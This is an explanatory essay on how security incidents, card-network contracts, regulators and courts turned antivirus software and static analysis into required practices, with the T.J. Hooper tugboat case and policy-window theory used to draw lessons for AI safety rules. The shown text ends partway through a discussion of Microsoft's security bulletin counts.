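# How Security Incidents Turned Voluntary Practices into Requirements, and What That Suggests for AI Safety

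## How a voluntary security practice becomes a requirement

Most routine computer security safeguards began as voluntary practices. Companies decided for themselves whether to adopt them, and nobody outside checked. Over the past four decades, card networks, insurers, regulators, government buyers and courts have come to insist on particular safeguards, and they can punish organisations that lack them. The usual explanation is that these requirements followed serious incidents, such as the spread of a virus or the theft of a retailer's records. That explanation is sometimes right. Whether it holds matters for artificial intelligence too, because people who want binding AI safety rules disagree about whether they will have to wait for a disaster.

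### Four practices

Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer and blocks or removes them. The oldest kind compares each file with a list of fragments from known viruses, so it works well only while its maker keeps the list up to date.

Static analysis is a job for the people who write software, not the people who use it. A tool reads a program's code without running it and flags probable mistakes, such as a place where the program could write more data to memory than it has reserved space for. Attackers use such mistakes to take control of a machine. The tools also raise false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

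Software makers correct flaws after release by issuing patches. A patch deadline (often called a patch SLA, for "service-level agreement") is a fixed time within which an organisation must fix a known flaw, usually by installing the patch. The deadline for a serious flaw might be two weeks. Delay is dangerous because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, like the ingredients list on a food packet. Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers took from elsewhere. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation with SBOMs can search them to see which of its programs contain that component, though it still has to fix those programs.

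### From habit to obligation

Each of these began as a voluntary practice that some organisations used and others could skip without penalty. A practice then tends to become expected. Standards bodies recommend it, competent peers use it, and a firm without it has to explain why after a break-in. It becomes an enforced baseline only when an outside party, the enforcer, checks for it and can punish its absence. Real cases are messier, since the same safeguard can be compulsory for a bank and optional for a shop, and governments sometimes withdraw a requirement.

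A practice can stay in the middle stage, recommended but not required, for a long time. After intruders stole millions of tax records from South Carolina's Department of Revenue, Governor Nikki Haley blamed the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for not instructing the state to encrypt the records. The IRS replied that NIST, the federal standards institute, was responsible for technical standards. *Learning from Cybersecurity Breaches* (Wolff, 2019) uses the episode to show how a long list of recommendations lets everyone blame someone else. NIST's catalogue at the time listed 170 controls for the most sensitive systems.

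Five kinds of enforcer can end that sort of argument, using different tools. Card networks use contracts. A shop that wants to take card payments must agree to the networks' security standard, PCI DSS. The networks and banks have a strong motive to impose it because they bear much of the cost of card fraud. In 2005 thieves took 45.6 million card numbers from the US retailer TJX after getting in through one shop's weakly encrypted wireless network. Card networks and banks sued. PCI DSS applied to shops through private contracts, but it specified a stronger form of wireless encryption, and for that reason, Wolff writes, courts and reporters treated the absence of that encryption as the mistake that demonstrated negligence.

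Insurers can refuse cover, charge more for it or dispute a claim. They also lose money when a safeguard is missing, so in principle they are good enforcers. In 2019, however, Wolff found that most lacked the expertise to audit their customers and could not rely on lists of best practices, because little evidence linked those practices to fewer losses.

Regulators can make a security practice mandatory through fines and orders. Thaw (2014), in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation*, explains that in the United States, federal rules for health and financial data mostly require a firm to write a security plan and follow it. State laws are less direct. They require a firm to announce the loss of customers' data unless it has taken specified precautions, typically encryption, so in effect they direct firms to encrypt. Thaw compared breach records from 2000 to 2010 and found that firms subject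 to both kinds of rule prevented breaches substantially better than firms subject to only one. This finding is only suggestive, because the state laws themselves brought many breaches to light and so affected the number recorded.

Government buyers can make a safeguard a condition of sale even if they have no power to fine anyone. They often do this by asking for an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier follows specified practices. A supplier that cannot sign loses the sale, and one that signs falsely risks a fraud claim.

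All of these depend on somebody who has leverage and cares about the loss. Without such a party, even a cheap and familiar precaution can stay optional. In 2013 attackers forced the anti-spam group Spamhaus offline by bouncing traffic off "open resolvers", internet address servers that answer queries from anybody. Operators had long known to restrict these servers, yet one project counted 21.7 million open ones. The operators suffered almost none of the harm from the attack.

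Negligence law, the remaining means of enforcement, can apply to a party that nobody has regulated or signed a contract with. It also lets courts decide what counts as reasonable care when a trade has not agreed on it. The leading American case on that point concerns radios on tugboats.

### The T.J. Hooper

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal to New York and New England. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, a harbour of refuge, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on 10 March after the tugs had taken off their crews. Four other tugs, also towing three barges each, had left at the same time and stopped at the breakwater on the 8th. Three of their masters testified that they had received government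 weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, but these belonged to the masters, one was home-made, and neither worked properly.

The tugs' owner pointed out that no statute required a radio. The only radio law applied to steamers carrying fifty or more people and concerned transmitters for calling for help. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, still found a duty based on custom. One captain had estimated that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, which Coxe considered an almost universal practice. By that reasoning, a precaution becomes obligatory once nearly everyone takes it.

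The appeal court reached the same result in July 1932, but for different reasons. Judge Learned Hand's opinion, which Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) reproduces in full, found no custom of supplying radios. Only one towing company supplied them to its tugs, and the others relied, if at all, on radios their crews brought aboard. Hand held that the lack of a custom did not help the owner, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and so cannot set its own test. Some precautions, he wrote, are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

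That line made the case famous, but it went further than the case required, because some operators already used radios. Hand wrote a few sentences later that where some have thought a device necessary, a court may at least conclude that "they were right, and the others too slack." This narrower point is more useful for computer security, because it means a court can judge other firms by the standard that a careful minority has set.

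Hand's reasons were practical. A suitable set cost little and was reasonably reliable, it brought forecasts twice a day, and a tug with half a mile of heavy barges behind it could not easily get out of trouble. In 1947, in another barge case, he turned this kind of weighing into algebra. An owner is negligent who omits a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

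B < P × L

For the tugs, B was the price of a radio. B is also fairly easy to estimate for a software safeguard. It is harder to estimate how far the safeguard lowers P, and Wolff found the evidence on that question thin.

Later courts have mostly drawn a moderate lesson. In a 2002 ruling listed by Go Syfert, a federal appeals court held that industry custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable, because an entire industry may be negligent. But Richard Epstein, in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, still defends custom as a guide in a wide range of tort and contract disputes. His defence seems strongest where the parties deal with one another regularly and can bargain over how much care to take. It seems weaker where a hospital buys a file-transfer product and uses it to send the records of a patient who has never heard of it.

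Accellion, the maker of such a product, argued in a US federal court that it owed no duty to people in that position because they were not its direct customers. According to law.co.il's *U.S. Federal Court Decision Highlights Duty of Care in Software Security* (2024), the court disagreed because Accellion controlled the product's security updates and profited from the product, which created a "special relationship" with the people whose data it handled. The ruling let the claim go forward but did not decide whether Accellion had been careless or what careful conduct would have been. Tschider's *Locking Down Reasonable Cybersecurity Duty* proposes a standard that Hand would probably have recognised, with a fixed part that draws on industry practice and a variable part that depends on the risk in the particular situation.

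Courts are slow, though. More than four years passed between the storm and the appeal ruling, which bound only one tug owner over one voyage. A legislature, an agency or a private body with wide reach has to act to create a general rule, and much public policy research examines when they do.

### Disasters and ready-made remedies

In a 1984 book based on interviews with people in US health and transport policy, the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems competing for attention, proposals, and politics, meaning who holds office and what they believe the public wants. Change becomes likely when the three meet, in a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that most windows close before anything happens, and attention often jumps to a new problem before anybody can design an answer to the old one. Proposals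 may therefore have to exist in advance, so a disaster tends to promote a remedy somebody has already drafted.

A disaster can open a policy window. Kingdon called such occurrences focusing events, and he used the term loosely, applying it to crises, symbols and politicians' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster*, while studying earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a potential focusing event, in Birkland's sense, as a sudden and fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or reveals possible harm to it, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will focus attention.

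Some computer incidents fit this definition better than others. A worm that stops work in offices around the world on the same morning fits it well, but a theft of records that a company discovers after a year and discloses in a press release hardly fits it, even if the theft does more damage.

DeLeo and colleagues also report that many disasters lead to no serious attempt at change, and that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, which open more often as experience of a problem accumulates. The standard example of an event that did matter is the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises some of the earlier theory, argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create policies by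 themselves. Advocates connect the newly noticed problem to a policy that has not yet been adopted, while opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and the costs become clear.

### Four questions for any incident

An incident that precedes a rule may have caused it, sped it up, or only been cited in its introduction. Telling these cases apart requires four kinds of evidence.

If careful firms already used a safeguard before an incident and a standards body had already written it down, the incident did not create the safeguard, though it may still have made it mandatory. A safeguard that ordinary firms have managed to run is a stronger candidate for a general rule than one used only by a few rich banks.

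A rule is more likely to have come from an incident if its text or drafting history cites that incident. Dates alone can mislead. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases relevant to the AI debate over "warning shots", records that US nuclear safety regulation was already tightening before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, even though the accident looks like the origin of strict regulation. It also records that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dated from 1975 and that many planned plants had been cancelled before the accident. A citation is better evidence than a date, but it is imperfect because drafters like to mention whatever is in the news. If a draft from before the incident already contains the requirement, that is strong evidence against the incident being its source.

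A rule's effect also depends on what it demands and who can punish violations. Laws passed after a disaster may change very little, and DeLeo and colleagues point out that many simply send more money to existing programmes without examining whether they work. A rule that only recommends a safeguard, or requires it without anyone checking, leaves the practice roughly as it was.

The last question, and often the hardest, is whether the practice would have prevented or limited the incident. Birkland observes that advocates often claim this about the remedy they favour, so the claim needs to be checked against what happened. At TJX, better wireless encryption would have blocked the thieves' way in. But after getting in, they still had to reach the central servers, copy the data and sell it, and Wolff argues that intruders generally switch to another way in when one is blocked.

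Even in the tugboat case, the evidence is mixed. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would certainly have headed for the breakwater if he had received the forecast, so a working radio would have kept his tow out of the storm. But the barges were in poor shape. Before leaving port, the *Northern 30* had been taking on a foot or more of water a day. Coxe thought the *Northern 17* was overloaded, and the pumps failed on both barges. Hand thought that sound barges would probably have survived the gale, and the court left the tugs' owner and the barges' owner to share the loss.

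## Viruses, email worms and the antivirus requirement, 1988 to 2005

Antivirus software became common sooner than the other three practices. Later rules required updates as well as installation because scanners rely on lists that makers extend as they find new viruses. When a maker obtains a new virus, its analysts pick out a string of bytes, called a signature, that appears in the virus and is unlikely to appear in ordinary programs. They add it to the list and send the new version to customers.

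Somebody has to catch a specimen of a virus before a signature scanner can protect anyone else. Virus writers exploited this by changing their code, since a small edit could break the match with a known signature. By the early 1990s some viruses encrypted themselves with a new key at each infection, which left scanners few fixed strings to look for. Antivirus makers could loosen their signatures in response, but this would cause more false alarms.

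### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet, then a research network of some 60,000 computers. GAO, Congress's auditor, calls it a virus in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), but notes that technical writers often prefer "worm". A worm spreads by itself, while a virus in the narrow sense needs a person to pass it on, usually unknowingly. Morris's program used flaws in two utility programs, guessed passwords, and used a feature that let computers on a local network accept connections from one another without a password. It destroyed no files but clogged machines with copies of itself, and university programmers took about two days to clear most sites.

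Nobody counted the machines infected by the Morris worm. The usual figure of 6,000 came from press accounts, and GAO traced it to an estimate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the worm had reached a tenth of the computers there. Somebody then applied that share to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who queried users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 machines and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The $100,000 figure looks too low, since two government laboratories together reported losses of $172,500. Later accounts have inflated the figures. *The NSA versus Morris* (Botezatu, 2008), a post on the blog of the antivirus maker Bitdefender, credits GAO with an estimate of $10 million to $100 million.

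The worm led directly to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Government and university specialists held a post-mortem on 8 November, and the first recommendation in Castro's *Recommendations from the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation* was a central coordination centre where site managers could report problems and obtain solutions. Within days the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up CERT at Carnegie Mellon University, with a core of five people and more than a hundred specialists on call. CERT could recommend measures, but GAO noted that it had "no authority" to impose them.

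The worm did not help make antivirus compulsory. Antivirus would not have stopped it, because no signature for it existed and it ran on larger machines, whereas almost all earlier viruses had attacked personal computers. GAO blamed weak passwords, slow repairs and the lack of anyone in charge. The official responses it listed were response centres, guidance and statements of ethics.

### Michelangelo, Melissa and ILOVEYOU

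The Michelangelo virus caused much alarm but little damage in 1992. It spread on floppy disks and lay dormant until 6 March, the artist's birthday, when it overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected computer that someone switched on. Newspapers carried forecasts of up to five million ruined machines, some of them from people who sold antivirus software. Later estimates put the number at perhaps ten or twenty thousand. The warnings may explain some of the difference, because many people bought a scanner beforehand, but nothing suggests that those scanners found anything close to five million copies.

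Viruses that travelled by floppy disk took months to spread, so monthly antivirus updates were good enough. Email shortened that to hours. Melissa, released on 26 March 1999, arrived as a Word document that, when opened, mailed itself to the first fifty entries in the recipient's address book. Several large companies shut down their email to contain it. ILOVEYOU, in May 2000, mailed itself to every entry and also overwrote files. It was a plain-text script, so anyone who received it could edit it and send out a variant that the first antivirus signatures might miss.

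The damage figures for Melissa and ILOVEYOU are unreliable. Melissa's author, David Smith, accepted in a plea agreement that it had cost more than $80 million, but the lawyers settled on that figure and nobody had measured it. Published estimates for ILOVEYOU ran from hundreds of millions of dollars to around ten billion. Estimators mostly multiplied a guessed number of machines by a guessed cost of staff time, which was no better than the method behind the Morris figure.

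Most large organisations already had antivirus software before Melissa spread in 1999. In the 1998 edition of an annual survey that the Computer Security Institute, a trade body, ran with the FBI, more than nine in ten respondents reported using it. The respondents were a few hundred security staff who chose to reply, mostly at sizeable organisations, so the survey shows little about smaller ones. It also doesn't show whether respondents kept the software up to date.

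### Visa's rules for online shops

The antivirus requirement that lasted came from the card industry. In August 2000 Visa announced ten security rules for online payments, including one to use antivirus software and update it regularly. The ILOVEYOU worm had spread three months earlier, but Reuters' *Visa Sets Net Security Measures* (2000) gives Visa's motives as online fraud, consumer confidence and a wish to avoid government regulation. The fraud rate for online sales was more than three times the rate for cards overall, and Visa's head of risk management said the biggest source was stolen account numbers.

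According to The Register's *Visa to 'monitor' e-commerce security* (2000), online merchants bore most of the cost of this fraud, because card companies did not cover disputed charges when the shop had never seen the card. Merchants therefore had a reason to want better security, but not necessarily to pay for their own. A thief who steals card numbers from one shop can spend them at another, so the careless shop may lose very little. Visa, however, had contracts with all of these shops, directly or through a bank.

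Visa began with a voluntary period in which merchants assessed themselves, and planned to start monitoring in May 2001. Pinsent Masons' *Visa sets new rules for ISPs and merchants* says the rules would bind all online merchants by the end of 2001. Visa was nervous about acting alone. MasterCard had published guidelines but did not enforce them, and Bank Systems & Technology's *Visa Imposes May 1 Deadline On Web Merchants* pointed out that fines might drive merchants to Visa's competitors. About 50 merchants had agreed to comply at that point.

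Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program required selected merchants to hire an outside security firm to audit them. Under Visa's guide for these firms, *Security Audit Procedures and Reporting*, the auditor had to check that each server in a sample ran antivirus software, with automatic updates, periodic scans and logs switched on. The auditor's report went to Visa, and the merchant needed it to keep accepting Visa cards. The merchant's bank was financially responsible for the merchant's compliance.

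The early audits varied in quality. Franz (2004), a practitioner who had been through one, recalls in *Visa's Digital Dozen* that any services firm could do the work at first, and that some spent a day or two on it while others spent three weeks or more. Visa later drew up a list of approved firms. Visa's rules also spread as advice. Allen (2003) wrote in *Re*, a mailing-list post from CERT, that the team had put Visa's requirements, by then twelve, into its guide for senior managers. CERT could recommend these requirements but, unlike Visa, had no power to enforce them.

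### The health privacy rule

American health regulators took a looser approach. HHS, the federal health department, published a draft of its Security Rule on 12 August 1998, more than seven months before Melissa. Interhack's *Provisions of the Final Regulation*, a reprint of part of the official text, shows that the draft had included "virus checking" among its features and that the department removed it as redundant. The department kept a separate item on teaching staff about virus protection, but renamed it "protection from malicious software" in the final rule of February 2003. It explained in the Federal Register (2003) that it had never meant to leave out worms.

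The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003) calls for "Procedures for guarding against, detecting, and reporting malicious software". The clause appears under staff training, does not mention antivirus software, and is labelled "addressable". A hospital must consider an addressable measure and adopt it if it is reasonable in the circumstances. Otherwise, the hospital must write down why it is not reasonable and use an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable. GAO noted in 2003 that the draft rule had 69 features, while the final rule had 13 compulsory specifications and made its other specifications addressable.

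Most organisations had to comply by 21 April 2005, according to the Alabama Department of Public Health. They assessed their own compliance, and the government mostly investigated after a complaint. Until Congress raised civil penalties in 2009, they were at most $100 a violation, capped at $25,000 a year for repeats of the same violation. In June 2006 a clinic without antivirus software could still be within the law if it had a good written reason. The clause was unchanged in June 2026, although HHS had proposed a stricter rule in January 2025.

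### PCI DSS

By 2004 a shop that took several kinds of card faced several security programmes. TaoSecurity's *Payment Card Industry Security Guidelines* (2005) lists four, from Visa, MasterCard, American Express and Discover, and describes how one common standard, PCI DSS, replaced them. Version 1.0, dated 15 December 2004, had twelve requirements, most of them close to Visa's.

Requirement 5 in Visa's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2004) reads: "Use and regularly update anti-virus software or programs." Firms must deploy antivirus on all systems "commonly affected by viruses", such as PCs and servers, and must keep it current, running and able to produce logs. This is slightly narrower than Visa's earlier version, which covered "all systems". The standard's stated reason for the rule is that many viruses enter a network through employees' email.

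The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded in 2006, maintains the standard, and the card companies enforce it by contract. Smaller merchants certify their own compliance each year, while larger ones need a qualified outside assessor. According to Visa's *PCI DSS compliance*, Visa charges any penalty to the merchant's bank. This gives banks a reason to press merchants to comply, and they usually pass the cost on to the merchant.

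Fines were modest at first. insideARM put Visa's total at $3.4 million in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, and reported that banks would soon pay $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant without proof of compliance. The best-documented penalty followed the theft at the retailer TJX. eWeek found in court papers that Visa had fined TJX's card processor $880,000 in the summer of 2007, including $500,000 for the seriousness of the breach. Visa threatened a further $100,000 a month because TJX was still storing card data that the rules required it to delete. The TJX penalties did not concern antivirus software, but a merchant without it could be penalized through the same contract and bank.

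### Whether an outbreak caused the requirement

No single outbreak made antivirus a requirement. Most large firms ran it before Melissa, and HHS had already written virus checking into a draft rule. Franz observed that companies following any of the common security standards would find nothing alarming in Visa's list. Antivirus is therefore closer to the tugboat radios as Judge Coxe saw them, an almost universal custom, than to a new device that a whole trade had neglected.

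The wording of the rules supports the same conclusion, since neither the health clause nor Requirement 5 names an outbreak. Melissa and ILOVEYOU probably influenced the remark about employees' email in PCI DSS, and the health department's change of wording shows that the drafters were thinking about worms by 2003. But those are adjustments to a requirement that already existed. Code Red and Nimda, the server worms of 2001, came after Visa had published its list.

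Card thefts are a better explanation, at least for the timing of enforcement. Bank Systems & Technology attributed Visa's tougher line to thefts at two online retailers, CD Universe and Egghead. The CD Universe theft involved as many as 300,000 card numbers, according to InternetNews' *Hack Results in Action by Credit Card Firms*. But Egghead disclosed its break-in only in December 2000, four months after antivirus appeared in Visa's rules, and observers told the magazine that Visa had been considering its ultimatum for some time. Franz dates the programme's approval to 1999. The thefts may have brought the deadline forward or made it easier to defend, but they were not why Visa required antivirus. It would have been an odd remedy anyway, because a virus scanner does little to stop an intruder from copying a shop's customer database.

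Antivirus would have done more against the email worms, though only for people who received the new signature before they opened the attachment. The worms were therefore a good reason to update regularly, but they did much less to produce law. In the autumn of 2003, after another year of damaging worms, Representative Adam Putnam drafted a bill that would have required companies to audit their security. The following June, a few weeks after the Sasser worm, *Is Regulation Inevitable for Enterprise Security?* (Dignan, 2004) described the bill, which Congress never passed, as still stuck in a working group of trade associations.

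Repeated outbreaks made antivirus so common that anyone writing a security checklist would include it. It became compulsory for shops because card fraud gave Visa a reason to write a checklist, and contracts let Visa punish shops that ignored it. Requirement 5 would probably have existed without ILOVEYOU, but it is harder to imagine without online card fraud.

### How well the scanners worked

In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every possible virus. In practice, scanners missed new malware fairly often. In 2008 Jon Oberheide and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran about 7,000 malicious programs through ten antivirus products. Used together, the ten detected recent threats 35 per cent better than a single product did. PCI DSS required only one up-to-date scanner, so a firm with just that was missing a good deal. In 2014 an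 executive at Symantec told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus caught about 45 per cent of attacks. He was promoting the company's newer products at the time, but Symantec was also a leading antivirus maker.

Malware written for one victim is the hardest for antivirus software to catch, because no signature exists until somebody finds it. *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2010), the record of a March 2009 hearing, describes how intruders put code on servers at every store of the grocery chain Hannaford and copied card details at the checkout. Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were using its customers' card numbers. The next day, it received a PCI certificate covering all twelve requirements, including antivirus.

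The card industry changed the wording of its antivirus requirement as scanning became less effective. A later version, in Visa's *Data security compliance*, begins "Protect all systems against malware" before mentioning antivirus updates. Version 4.0, published in 2022, dropped the word "antivirus" from the heading and let firms replace periodic scans with continuous analysis of how programs behave. By then, insurers had begun asking their customers for much the same thing, called endpoint detection.

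## Microsoft, payment cards and static analysis, 1996 to 2014

Static analysis lets software makers find, before release, some of the mistakes in ordinary programs that many worms exploit and that antivirus software does not fix. Customers suffer most of the harm from a flaw, while the maker pays to look for it, so there was no obvious outside party to insist on the practice. Microsoft made it compulsory for its own programmers in 2004. Outside requirements came later and were much weaker.

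### How a tool finds a missing check

The short C function below receives a message from the network. The first byte of the message is the length of a user's name, and the name follows.

```c
void read_name(int sock) {
    unsigned char msg[256];
    char name[32];

    recv(sock, msg, sizeof msg, 0);
    int len = msg[0];
    memcpy(name, msg + 1, len);
    add_user(name, len);
}
```

The program reserves 32 bytes for the name, then copies as many bytes as the sender specifies. That length is stored in a single byte, which can hold any number up to 255, so a hostile sender can make the program write up to 223 bytes past the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, and the extra bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

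An analysis tool can find this fault by tracking untrusted data. Its built-in list of functions that bring in outside data includes `recv`, so it marks everything in `msg` as untrusted. The next line copies one byte of `msg` into `len`, so the tool marks `len` as untrusted too and records that it may be anything from 0 to 255. When the tool reaches `memcpy`, where an untrusted length is dangerous, it prints a warning because nothing has limited `len` to 32 or less. If the programmer inserts `if (len > 32) return;` before the copy, the range shrinks to 0 to 32 and the warning disappears.

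If a separate program in front of this one already rejects names longer than 32 bytes, the copy is safe, but the tool analyzes only this program and still gives a warning. The tool can also easily miss a real flaw. If one function stores the message in a shared structure and another takes it out much later, the tool may fail to trace where the data came from and give no warning.

Better engineering can reduce these errors but cannot remove them. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that program checking is undecidable, meaning no automatic procedure can settle every question about every program, so every tool approximates. His example is a program that divides by X + 1 − Y. The pairs it produces, such as X = 5, Y = 7 and X = 13, Y = 21, never make the divisor zero. But a tool that tracks only that X lies between 3 and 27 and Y between 4 and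 32 must allow for any divisor from −28 to 24, including zero, so it gives a false alarm.

Tool makers therefore choose which error to tolerate. Some tools, such as Polyspace, try to report every possible fault of certain kinds and accept many false alarms. Others, such as Coverity, accept missing some faults to keep the list short enough for people to read. Monniaux's *Analyse statique* shows why a company might prefer the second kind. If a tool raises alarms on only 3 per cent of the lines in a 200,000-line program, programmers have 6,000 alarms to investigate, nearly all of them false.

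### Lint and Ariane 5

Programmers had used simple checkers by choice since the late 1970s, when Stephen Johnson at Bell Labs wrote lint for C programs. Lint pointed out suspicious constructions, such as a single equals sign where the programmer probably meant two, but it did not try to work out everything a program might do when it ran.

A rocket failure encouraged the more ambitious kind of analysis. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). Software in the navigation unit had tried to convert a number above 32,767 to a 16-bit format that could not hold it, and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software on the same data, so it failed too. The engineers had reused the program from Ariane 4, and the calculation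 that failed served no purpose after lift-off.

The board recommended a review of all flight software, which included finding the code's unstated assumptions about the values that equipment would supply, according to ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*. An analyser can automate some of this work. Alain Deutsch analysed the Ariane 5 code at INRIA, the French computing research institute, and Monniaux traces Polyspace to that research. The Daedalus project's *Automatic Detection of Runtime Errors* lists overflow among the errors the tool detects. EADS, a main contractor for the rocket, had an obvious reason to buy Polyspace after an overflow destroyed the rocket. It went on to check all its Ada launcher code with the tool, including subcontractors' code, according to *EADS Ensures Launch Vehicle Dependability*, published by MathWorks, which sells Polyspace.

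The tool would probably have flagged the conversion, but it is less certain that the warning would have saved the rocket. The engineers had protected four of seven similar conversions and left three unprotected to save processor time, because on Ariane 4 those values could not grow too large. They might well have dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

### Code Red, Nimda and the Gates memo

Microsoft had analysis tools before it had a company-wide rule about using them. In 1999 it bought the firm that made PREfix, a tool that searches C and C++ code for faults like the one in `read_name`. According to eWEEK's *Gates*, in spring 2001 the company announced a Secure Windows Initiative, whose small team helped other programmers secure their work.

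Then two worms spread through IIS, Microsoft's web server. In July 2001, Code Red exploited a buffer overflow and, by one research group's count, infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. Nimda followed in September, spreading by email and shared folders as well as through web servers. Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies, told businesses hit by both worms to look at alternatives to IIS.

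A former member of Microsoft's security response centre recalls in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the worms pushed the team "to the breaking point". In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), Michael Howard, a member of the Windows security team, remembers customers reconsidering IIS, the compiler team planning automatic defences and Microsoft's researchers starting work on tools to find security bugs. In October a group working on .NET, the company's new software platform, found enough security bugs to stop development and look for more. In December Howard spent two hours explaining such bugs to Bill Gates and gave him a book on secure programming, which Gates read over the weekend.

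On 15 January 2002, Gates sent all full-time staff a memo announcing a programme called Trustworthy Computing, which The Register reproduced in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). He wrote that when adding features conflicted with fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." He mentioned "highly publicized computer viruses" in the same sentence as the September 11 attacks but named neither worm. He also tied the change to the success of .NET, which he said customers would not adopt unless they trusted it. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted this as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top.

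Microsoft was therefore already working on secure development before the worms, but the worms probably explain why a small team's project became company policy. The memo alone is weak evidence for this. The insiders' recollections are stronger evidence, although they date from ten and twenty years later. Better code analysis could plausibly have caught the overflow that Code Red used, but it would have helped less against Nimda, which exploited a fault in how IIS handled web addresses. Microsoft had also published a fix for the Code Red flaw about a month before the worm appeared, so customers who installed it promptly were safe from the worm without any change in how Microsoft wrote software.

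### The Security Development Lifecycle

In early 2002 Microsoft's Windows engineers stopped normal work to look for security faults. *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002) reports Gates's figures of more than 8,500 engineers, two months and over $100 million. Another Microsoft executive later gave figures of 11,000 engineers, ten weeks and $200 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Promises a More Secure 2003*. The company did not explain the difference, but the larger figures may cover more teams.

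Microsoft then turned this one-off effort into a standing process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). eWEEK dates its formal start to January 2004. Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* quotes Steve Lipner, who helped to run the SDL, as saying that senior management approved it a little later that year. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what a product team had to do: list likely threats to each component, scan its code with PREfix and a lighter tool called PREfast, review code by hand, and fuzz the program, which meant feeding it malformed input to see whether it broke. A security team from outside the product group then did a final review.

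The rule covered software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Howard told eWEEK that this was about 90 per cent of the products Microsoft shipped. Games for very young children were exempt, provided they did not weaken the computer's security. Researchers at Microsoft told Monniaux that analysis tools ran automatically whenever a programmer tried to change the shared code, and that the programmer had to fix the cause of any warning or justify leaving it.

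Static analysis was compulsory for Windows programmers but still voluntary for Microsoft. The company wrote the rule, chose the exemptions and employed the reviewers, and its managers could have relaxed the rule without asking anyone. Lipner and Howard describe the final review as advice to top management on whether a product could withstand attack, and stress that it is more than a pass or a fail. Customers could respond to poor security by leaving, but they could not check whether a team had run PREfix.

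Other software makers had no obligation to adopt the process. Lipner urged them to adopt parts of it, according to eWEEK, and Microsoft included a version of PREfast in Visual Studio 2005, its toolkit for programmers. Both steps made the practice easier to copy.

### Forty bulletins and nine

In response to Microsoft's announcement of Trustworthy Computing, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) warned that trust has to be earned and that progress towards it is hard to measure. Two years later Microsoft offered as a measure the number of security bulletins, the notices it issues when it fixes flaws. For Windows it counted only bulletins rated "critical" or "important".

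| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days after each release | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Several things besides better code could have contributed to the fall from 40 to 9. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had an "important" rating, so staff later re-rated its bulletins on the newer scale. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) defends this as applying the same test to both products, which seems fair, though Microsoft was rating its own products.

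Bulletins are also an awkward unit to count, because one can cover many flaws. Microsoft moved to monthly patches in October 2003, so it had more opportunity to combine fixes for nearly half of the Windows Server 2003 period. Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* of April 2004, just after the 320 days ended, covers several flaws. Microsoft rated one of them, which the Sasser worm used a few weeks later, as critical on Windows 2000 and low on Windows Server 2003. Customers of the newer system were safer from that flaw, but the mistake was still in its code.

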